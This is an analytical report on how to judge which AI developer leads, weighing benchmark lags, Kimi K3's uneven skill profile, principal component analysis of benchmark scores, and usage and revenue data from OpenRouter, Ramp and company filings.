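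Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 long attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In a separate test of finding weaknesses, code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so such a test evidently measures memory as well as skill. Irregular has seen this in closed models too, so the effect on the gap between open and closed models is unclear.

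Epoch AI's furniture test is very different from a hacking benchmark. In an early version, staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked at which step each part was first used. The September 2026 version tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three furniture builds. Epoch AI reports that scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open models were about seven months behind.

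With 60 independent questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. Scores rose by about 5 points a month, so chance alone could easily change the measured lag by a month. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because photos of the same piece of furniture aren't independent. The test adds an example of a typical lag in a skill that developers have had less reason to train for than coding.

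### Kimi K3's uneven profile

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far a model's position can vary between domains. scaling01 looked at its results in July 2026, a day after its release. In votes on web pages built by models, it beat every other model, including Claude Fable 5. On KernelBench, which tests how well models write code that makes full use of a graphics chip, it was level with Claude Fable 5 at the top. scaling01 points out that this skill is valuable to AI developers because faster code makes their experiments cheaper.

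Kimi K3 was well behind in cyber skills and mathematics. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57% on the same benchmark in CAISI's July report. These scores come from different rounds of testing, and GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint tests but 21% in CAISI's report. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but Kimi K3 trailed Mythos Preview by 25 points.

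| Measure | Where Kimi K3 stood | Lag in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on web pages | First | None |
| KernelBench (graphics chips) | Joint first | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | Just below Claude Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| ExploitBench | Below GPT-5.5, from April | At least 2.8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December | More than 7 months |

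Someone who builds websites could reasonably say Moonshot had caught up, while a mathematician could say it was more than half a year behind. The overall figures depend on how much of each kind of work the index includes.

On the 32-step range, the result also depends on whether one compares average or best attempts. On average, Kimi K3 stopped well short of the leading American models. But UK AISI / CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. Measuring whether a model can do something at all will therefore show a smaller gap than measuring how often it succeeds.

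A model can have an uneven profile because its developer concentrated on certain kinds of work or tuned it to certain tests. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3, and thinks this may have made it worse at generalising to other work. If Moonshot concentrated on web design, a buyer should find the model good at web pages that nobody has tested. If it tuned the model to please leaderboard voters, the advantage might disappear on the buyer's real projects. Held-out tests in the model's strongest domains would help to distinguish these explanations. Mathematics and hacking scores can't, because they would be lower in either case.

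### How much one dimension explains

Profiles as uneven as Kimi K3's would be surprising if all skills improved together. Researchers test whether they do with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If skills were unrelated, no single sum would account for much of the variation.

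Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to the data behind the ECI. The largest component accounts for about half of the variation. The benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for it all have positive and fairly similar weights, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond's science questions. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others, and Epoch AI calls this component general capability.

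The next component gives positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scores lowest, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The component is only slightly larger than random data would produce, so it could be due to chance, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and agents.

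Correlations between benchmarks also seem to support a single dimension. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a benchmark typically predicts rankings in other categories nearly as well as in its own.

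However, these correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Nearly every model from 2025 beats nearly every model from 2020 at everything, so any two benchmarks that cover both years will agree. Suppose that four yearly generations of models average 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in both coding and mathematics. Within each generation, models differ by a standard deviation of 5 points in each skill, and the two skills are unrelated. The correlation across all the models is

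500 / (500 + 25) = 0.95

where 500 is the variance between generations and 25 is the variance within them. A single component would account for about 98% of the variation. Yet knowing which of this year's models is best at coding would tell us nothing about which is best at mathematics.

People who ask who is ahead are comparing models of about the same age, so what matters is whether benchmarks agree about those models. Epoch AI makes the same point about its correlations, and notes that benchmarks may well rank models differently when only recent ones are included. The same objection applies to Ho and colleagues' finding that a single ECI score predicts benchmark results, because they tested it on models released years apart.

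Other factor analyses don't settle how many dimensions there are. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three underlying abilities in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić (2023) found a single general one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds release dates to the analysis, which covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. It also points out that "general intelligence" in psychology means that abilities are correlated, and that having many abilities isn't enough.

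### Why skills might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises this ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund the work on each skill.

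Forecasts of a lead depend heavily on which view is right. If the deep view is right, a follower that has truly caught up in coding should soon catch up in mathematics, and one overall lag is a good guide to every domain, including untested ones. If the contingent view is right, a follower can close the gap in the domains it spends on and fall further behind in others. A short overall lag would then be weak evidence of a short lag in a domain that the index leaves out.

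Early language models are evidence for the deep view, because training them simply to predict text from the web improved their results on many language tasks at once. Epoch AI thinks Claude is slight evidence for the contingent view, since the effort that made it excellent at agent tasks didn't make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Kimi K3's profile also supports the contingent view, but one model isn't enough to settle the question, particularly if tuning to tests explains some of its strengths.

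In the contingent world, the mix of benchmarks also affects who is catching up. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that benchmarks shift to new topics every 12 to 18 months, and that each topic needs different training. If a follower matched the leader on last year's topics just as evaluators added tests of something new, its overall lag would grow even though its models had not lost any skill.

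### One number or a profile

Evaluators could give each model several abilities in the statistical model itself. With two, the ECI's equation would become

score(m, b) = σ(α_b C_m + β_b K_m − D_b)

where C_m and K_m are the model's two abilities, α_b and β_b are how strongly benchmark b depends on each, and D_b again represents difficulty. This would fit uneven models better, but it needs more results per model, and new models usually have few. It also doesn't produce a single ranking, because someone still has to decide how much each ability counts.

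A simpler option is to publish a lag for each domain next to the overall one. This gives a cyber defender or a software company the number it needs, and it makes disagreements like the one over Kimi K3 easier to understand. But each domain has fewer benchmarks than the whole index, so its lag is less certain. Suppose a follower is truly six months behind in each of five domains, and the measured lags have independent errors, each with a standard error of two months. The longest and shortest measured lags would differ by 4.7 months on average through chance alone.

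That is more than the difference between the four-month and seven-month lags that AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI found for open models, so those figures could all reflect a true lag that is the same in every domain. Kimi K3's lag ranges from none in web design to more than seven months in mathematics, which is harder to explain by chance.

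## What do usage and revenue say about who leads?

Anyone who builds an index has to decide how much coding should count relative to mathematics. Customers decide this for themselves when they choose a model for the work they need done. Economists call this revealed preference, on the reasoning that someone who buys one product when another was available must prefer it at the prices on offer.

Let v_A be what model A's work is worth to a customer and p_A what it costs, and define v_B and p_B in the same way for model B. Choosing A shows that

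v_A − v_B ≥ p_A − p_B

A customer who buys model A for $100 when model B costs $10 must think A's work is worth at least $90 more. If the prices were reversed, the customer might choose A even if they thought its work was worth up to $90 less. Buying the more expensive model is therefore much better evidence of quality than buying the cheaper one.

Customers' choices between two models show which is more capable only if customers know how well each model would do their work, can switch easily, face similar prices and have access to both. Even then, some people will choose a model for its speed or tone.

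### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models from different companies through one account, and publishes how many tokens each model handles, including both input and output. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Open-weight models' share of the traffic grew to about a third by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13% over the year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

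A year later, OpenRouter handled twice that many tokens in a single week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a total of 210 trillion for the week to 22 November. Chinese models handled 111 trillion and American ones 19 trillion, but these figures seem to cover only the nine most popular models. That leaves 80 trillion tokens not assigned to any country, so the Chinese share was at least 53% and the American share at least 9%.

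Headlines often misstate the total on which such a share is based. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* reported that Chinese models had captured 61% of the global market. The 61% was their share of tokens among OpenRouter's ten most popular models in one week of February 2026. The same models had 44% of all OpenRouter tokens that week.

OpenRouter's counts also cover only part of the global market, leaving out developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* found that OpenAI never ranked first in twelve months of OpenRouter data, probably because most of its customers buy from it directly. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform representative, but most of them work for OpenRouter, which benefits from evidence that customers want many models.

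A token of idle chat also counts as much as a token of difficult code. In 2025, roleplay and casual conversation often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter, while programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's.

Token share and revenue share can differ widely. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites OpenRouter data from mid-2025 in which closed models had about 80% of the tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, so they received 97% of the revenue.

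In the November 2026 figures, the leading Chinese models handled 5.8 times as many tokens as the leading American ones, so the American models earned more only if they cost over 5.8 times as much per token. An OpenRouter employee quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* said Chinese open models were 60–90% cheaper, which means American ones cost 2.5 to 10 times as much. That range includes 5.8, so either country's models could have earned more on the platform.

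Downloads are another common measure of an open-weight model's popularity. They can't be used to compare open models with closed ones, because nobody can download a closed model. They are also a poor measure of use, since one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and automated software may download the same file every day.

### What businesses pay for

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment services, publishes a monthly index of the AI companies its customers pay. The data cover more than 70,000 American businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Ramp gets publicity from the index but has no obvious reason to favour any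 of the three.

Many of these businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. Kharazian's earlier edition, *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. Ramp changed its method in June, which may account for some of the increase since that edition.

The index counts how many firms pay each company, not how much they pay, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. These are largely technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital, so a four-point lead among all firms doesn't show which company they prefer.

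The panel's limits can be left out when others repeat its results. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. The figure apparently comes from Ramp and describes Ramp's customers, who may well be keener on new software than other businesses.

Ramp also estimates how many firms use open and Chinese models by counting payments to platforms that host them. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Of the businesses that used one, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Firms in this panel seem to use Chinese models alongside American ones more often than in place of them.

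Anthropic's lead is larger in surveys of enterprise buyers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 40% of large companies' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares match estimates from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists Menlo among Anthropic's investors, so Menlo profits if other investors believe the result. Ramp's independent data offer some support, but they don't show Anthropic passing OpenAI until April 2026. Both can be right, since the survey measures spending and Ramp counts firms.

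### A billion users and two revenue figures

In October 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic's audience is probably far smaller. Asianet Newsable put OpenAI's monthly users at 800 million in late 2025 and Anthropic's at 20 million, a ratio of 40 to 1.

Revenue puts the two companies in the opposite order. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, which cites the documents Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before its planned share sale. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives the same figure, from results that OpenAI shared with investors.

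Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users pay nothing, so that figure mostly counts people who have never had to decide whether ChatGPT is worth its price. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that nearly 100 million people pay. OpenAI's finance chief said consumers provide about half of its revenue, which comes to roughly $50 per paying user per quarter. Advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August, or about 23 cents a quarter for each person who doesn't pay.

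Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't fully comparable. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic often counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) shows how much this can matter. OpenAI had told investors that its annualized revenue (usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was close to $70 billion for September, but later said it was almost $50 billion. An unnamed person told Reuters that the higher figure came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting.

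Reuters also calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of sales made through them, and that those sales were half of its revenue last year. These numbers allow a rough adjustment in either direction:

| Accounting for the third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | 70% |
| Partners' share taken out of Anthropic's revenue | $15.6 billion | $10 billion | 56% |
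| OpenAI's revenue raised in the ratio of 70 to 50 | $17.0 billion | $14 billion | 21% |

Anthropic is ahead in every row, but the size of its lead depends on OpenAI's private calculations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* reports that OpenAI has accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue. Both companies were seeking money from many of the same investors, so each had a reason to prefer the accounting that made it look better.

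A revenue gap converts to months in the same way as a benchmark gap. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Interpolating between these figures suggests that Anthropic reached OpenAI's third-quarter level of $10 billion about 3.7 months before OpenAI did. But OpenAI had led in the first quarter, with about $5.7 billion, so Anthropic went from behind to far ahead in one quarter. This does not show that the relative capability of its models changed as much.

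Much of the change probably came from demand for coding agents. In Ramp's October data, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Revenue is therefore also a weighted index that favours whoever sells the best coding product.

By the autumn of 2026, the choice of measure decided which developer appeared to be ahead:

| Measure | Period | Ahead | Figures |
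|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users, OpenAI and Anthropic only | October | OpenAI | 1.2 billion for ChatGPT |
| Businesses paying, in Ramp's panel | October | Anthropic | 44.8%, against 40.6% for OpenAI |
| Revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic only | July–September | Anthropic | $17 billion, against $10 billion for OpenAI (unnamed source) |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week to 22 November | DeepSeek | 80 trillion for its two most popular models |

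Arena's voters, who compare anonymous answers and pay nothing, preferred a Google model that month.

### Price, defaults, law and habit

The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. The switch shows that DeepSeek's model was good enough for Lindy's work at its price, but not whether Claude was better. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), thinks 98% of customers won't pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model. If he is right, a leader could lose most of its customers even if it kept its technical advantage.

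Tian Feng, a Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reads the OpenRouter rankings as an endorsement of Chinese models' capabilities. He points out that DeepSeek stayed popular after raising the prices of its flagship models in August. However, the top-ranked model was V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek's cheaper line, so its position doesn't show that customers stayed with the models that became more expensive. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models led in tokens "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities".

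American developers compete on price too. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share, and Jin reports that the company made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in one quarter. Much of that loss presumably comes from spending on research and new models, but a company that can afford such losses can attract customers with prices that a poorer rival couldn't match.

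xAI's traffic in 2025 shows the effect of giving a model away. JDN found that xAI ranked first on OpenRouter from September to November and later dropped out of the top five. Aubakirova and colleagues report that xAI had made a model free for a time, including through some consumer apps, where the traffic suddenly broadened from programming to roleplay and other uses. People who open an app and use whichever model its maker has installed haven't compared it with anything. Giveaways can't explain most of the Chinese models' popularity, though. JDN calculates that free Chinese models account for only about 10% of all traffic on OpenRouter, while Chinese models as a whole reached nearly two-thirds in July 2026.

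The law can also restrict the choice. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and his Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. A cautious American company might therefore avoid Kimi K3 however well it performed. Likewise, a customer who buys the follower's model because the leader's is not legally available reveals nothing about the leader's model.

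Analysts disagree about how hard it is for companies to switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists what a company may have to rebuild when it changes models, such as connections to other software, access rules, prompt collections and internal tests. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models minimal. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. The teams that upgraded either were satisfied with their provider or didn't think switching was worth the trouble.

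### Does real work reveal what benchmarks miss?

Models can score well on benchmarks because they were tuned to the questions, but a company that uses a model every day soon notices if it invents facts or abandons long tasks. Spending might therefore reflect a kind of reliability that benchmarks don't measure. The best evidence for this comes from customers who pay more than they have to. In October, 69.5% of the AI spending that Ramp tracked by model went to the most powerful and expensive models, including Claude Opus and GPT-6 Astra, up from 67.7% a month earlier. The average price of a token fell by 21% over about the same period, so these customers had cheaper options.

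Aubakirova and colleagues think that user loyalty is a sign of a technical breakthrough. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. The researchers think these models were the first to solve some problem their users had. But early users may just be heavier users, and the researchers also say that customers build their systems around the first model that works. The data don't show whether users stay out of habit or because nothing else is as good.

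Users who switch are more informative. If moving to model A costs a customer s in time and trouble, the move shows that

v_A − v_B ≥ p_A − p_B + s

When a customer who already uses A stays, we can infer only that the difference in value is at least p_A − p_B − s. Some DeepSeek users left and came back a few months later, which suggests they tried an alternative and preferred DeepSeek, though its low price may have been the reason.

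OpenRouter is a good place to look for users switching models, because switching there takes little work. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models on the platform gain users quickly and level off within weeks. Some releases mainly take users from rivals, while others mainly attract new users, and many apps use several models at once. A new model's sudden popularity therefore doesn't prove that anyone abandoned an older one.

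MiniMax released M2.5 on 13 February 2026, and by the end of the month it was the most popular model on OpenRouter. M2.5 cost $0.30 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.6, so its popularity is weak evidence of which model was better.

The replacement of one DeepSeek model by another is easier to interpret. V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October. An updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, was already first with 33.6 trillion in the week to 25 October, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By late November the new version handled 65 trillion and the old one 15 trillion. Both models come from the same developer, so brand and nationality can't explain the shift. If the prices were also similar, users probably found the new version better, unless apps moved them to it automatically.

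Users moving to a more expensive model would be stronger evidence. Traffic to Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, doubled on OpenRouter to 5 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October. To interpret that growth, an analyst would need to know how many of its users had switched from a cheaper rival, how many had upgraded from an older Claude model and how many were still using it after a few months.

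A large company could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning each employee one of two models, charging both to the same budget and letting employees switch with one click. If employees kept switching from the model with higher benchmark scores to the other, the benchmarks would be missing something that matters in their work.
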